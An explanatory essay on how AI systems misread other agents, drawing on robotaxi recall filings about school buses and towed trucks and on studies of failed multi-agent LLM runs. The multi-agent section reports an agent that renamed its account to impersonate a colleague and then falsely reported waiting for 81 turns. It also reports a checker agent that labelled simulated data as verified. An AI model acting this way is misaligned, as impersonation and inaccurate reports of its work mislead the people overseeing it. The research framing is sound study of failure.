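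In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, but does not give the path the software predicted. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December 20 and January 12.

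If the software treated the towed pickup as steering itself, it was in effect modelling a driver who wasn't there. Otherwise, it made a mistake about how towed vehicles move. The second car didn't inherit the mistake from the first in either case. Both cars ran the same software, so both were likely to make the same mistake, much as two copies of a language model miss the same question.

Some failures look like modelling errors from outside but involve no prediction about another agent. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, disclosed in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stationary car might start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Having lost track of the person, the car would have no model, right or wrong, of what that person would do.

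### Misread intentions on the road

Zoox had filed another recall three weeks earlier, over a crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A passenger car was creeping out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered to the right. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the car instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided.

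In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributes the fault to how sure its robotaxi's software was, blaming an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a driver creeping out of a driveway. A driver who does this may intend to pull out, or may only want a better view before waiting. The two look alike until the driver stops, so the robotaxi couldn't tell which it was facing from the evidence it had.

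A hypothetical example shows why confidence matters so much. Suppose that swerving does no harm if the other car pulls out but causes a crash with a harm of 100 if it stops, while braking hard does a harm of 2 either way. Swerving is better only if the car has less than a 2% chance of stopping. Software that puts this chance at 1% will swerve, and if the real chance is 20%, it will crash in one in five such encounters. Software that puts the chance at 5% would also be badly wrong, but it would brake. Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and had updated its 270 vehicles by April 17.

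The clearest case of a misread intention led Waymo to recall 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this caused no trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted "the intended behavior of other agents". After that, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and the cars drove on to clear the way. When that vehicle was the school bus, the software had treated a bus waiting for children as one that intended to move.

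Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It finished updating the cars on November 17. Under the new software, a car must stay stopped for a school bus even when moving would clear the way. A car that follows this rule can be wrong about what the bus driver intends without driving past the bus, just as a bidder in a second-price auction can be wrong about a rival without losing money.

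### "No" from Michigan

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

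This is an inherited mistake, which passed from the assistant to the car. How Waymo's software weighs such answers isn't public, but a simple calculation shows what may have gone wrong. Say the car was 90% sure that the signals were active and took its assistants to be right 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

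and it makes sense to drive on. If assistants are right only 80% of the time about scenes like this one, the probability is still 69% and the car should stay where it is. As when A learned from B's detour, the harm comes from overrating the source.

The Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the bus. Four of them passed before the Waymo car moved and one followed it, so human drivers were making the same mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

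Most of the school-bus incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished its update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was adequate. The Austin case suggests that a car can pass a school bus for reasons other than the one Waymo identified.

Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, which apparently cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. The other followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also describes a car that drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. This looks like a misread intention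 if the software took the police for ordinary slow vehicles, but it may equally have recognised the roadblock and planned badly. In response, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now.

### Failed runs of AI agents

AI agents that work through language send each other messages in plain words, so a reader can often see where a false belief began and which agents repeated it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors this way through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems.

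In one run at a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent had a false second-order belief because it thought Alex knew about a question that Alex had never received.

In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps after the original error, where a step is one message. The mean gap was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. Invented facts led to visible failure after a median of 5 steps, and misread observations after a median of 8.5.

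Wang and colleagues describe a common path in which one agent forms a mistaken belief and sends it to another agent, and the belief then leads to an action. They do not count these inherited mistakes separately, but they do count how many parts of a system each error reached, such as an agent's own knowledge, the messages between agents, or the tools. The error stayed within one part in 10 runs, reached two in 42, and reached three or more in 43. The full path involves three parts, so at most 43 of the 95 runs can have followed it.

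In 10 runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task at the outset. The team members misread the user's intention because they inherited the manager's version of it, so they worked on a question the user hadn't asked.

In 68 runs (72%), a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, like the checker that noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The team typically changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief.

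These figures come from failures alone, which makes agents look worse at using evidence than they are. Suppose 1,000 runs each contain an early error and some evidence against it, and agents use the evidence and succeed in 900 of them. A study of only the 100 failures would find that agents almost always ignored the evidence.

The runs are also not records of agents at work in a business. Most are attempts at questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for AI assistants, and in 92 of the 95 runs the agents did nothing that affected a system anyone else used. The collections date from 2025, so the agents are old by current standards. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also notes gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail.

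### When agents fail each other

Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in more than 1,600 runs into 14 kinds. Six of these form a category called inter-agent misalignment, which made up 32% of the failures. (An earlier version of the paper put it at 37%.) Wang and colleagues applied the same labels to their own runs, and a run could have several:

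| Kind of failure | Share of all failures, Cemri and colleagues | Runs affected, of 95, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% | 43 |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | 15 |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | 12 |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Fewer than 5 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Fewer than 5 |
| Withholding information | 0.9% | Fewer than 5 |

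Despite the category's name, its most common failure is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen when no other agent is present. The failures most likely to involve a wrong model of another agent are not asking, ignoring and withholding, which together account for just under 10%.

In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervising agent tries to log in with the wrong user name. The agent operating the phone knows the user name has to be a phone number but doesn't say so, and the supervisor doesn't ask. Each has an unknown model of the other, since neither allows for what the other does or doesn't know.

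Labels like these describe symptoms, and the same symptom can have different causes. Wang and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent wrongly approved a result. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, and 6 with a corrupted handover between agents. Only those 6 directly concern what one agent passed to another.

### Causes assigned afterwards

Whoever reviews a run afterwards can misjudge what went wrong. In 25 of the runs whose raw logs Wang and colleagues examined, a language model provider's content filter had stopped the managing agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers had blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25. Wang and colleagues used a language model to produce their own labels and have not yet measured how well it agrees with people. In 59% of runs, the step that the model identified as the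 origin was within one step of the one that human labellers called decisive.

Companies that file recalls often disclose little about causes. Cruise and Waymo left the field for the cause blank in their filings on the bus and the towed truck, though they described the faulty predictions elsewhere. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 test vehicles that could move into a neighbouring lane without yielding to a vehicle there. Avride blamed "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The software may have failed to see the other vehicle, expected it to make room, or predicted it correctly but chosen a bad manoeuvre. Only wrongly expecting it to make room would be an error in modelling another driver. Avride's remedy blocks lane changes when a conflict is possible, which would help in more than one of these cases and so does not identify the cause.

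Public records contain almost nothing about correct predictions. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but no longer requires them to file a report for each month without one. Its inquiry into Waymo and school buses began when NHTSA staff found a single media report. Ten recorded mispredictions would be alarming in a thousand encounters but reassuring in a million, and the public usually can't find out how many encounters there were. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), which presents the regulator's crash statistics, therefore makes no claims about safety.

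A car can have a good safety record without understanding other drivers. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a car that keeps its distance and brakes early can avoid a crash even when it has wrongly predicted what the other driver will do. Companies could publish how often their cars' forecasts came true in ordinary traffic, including encounters in which nothing happened. That would measure prediction directly, although a car might correctly forecast that a bus will stop without any model of why.
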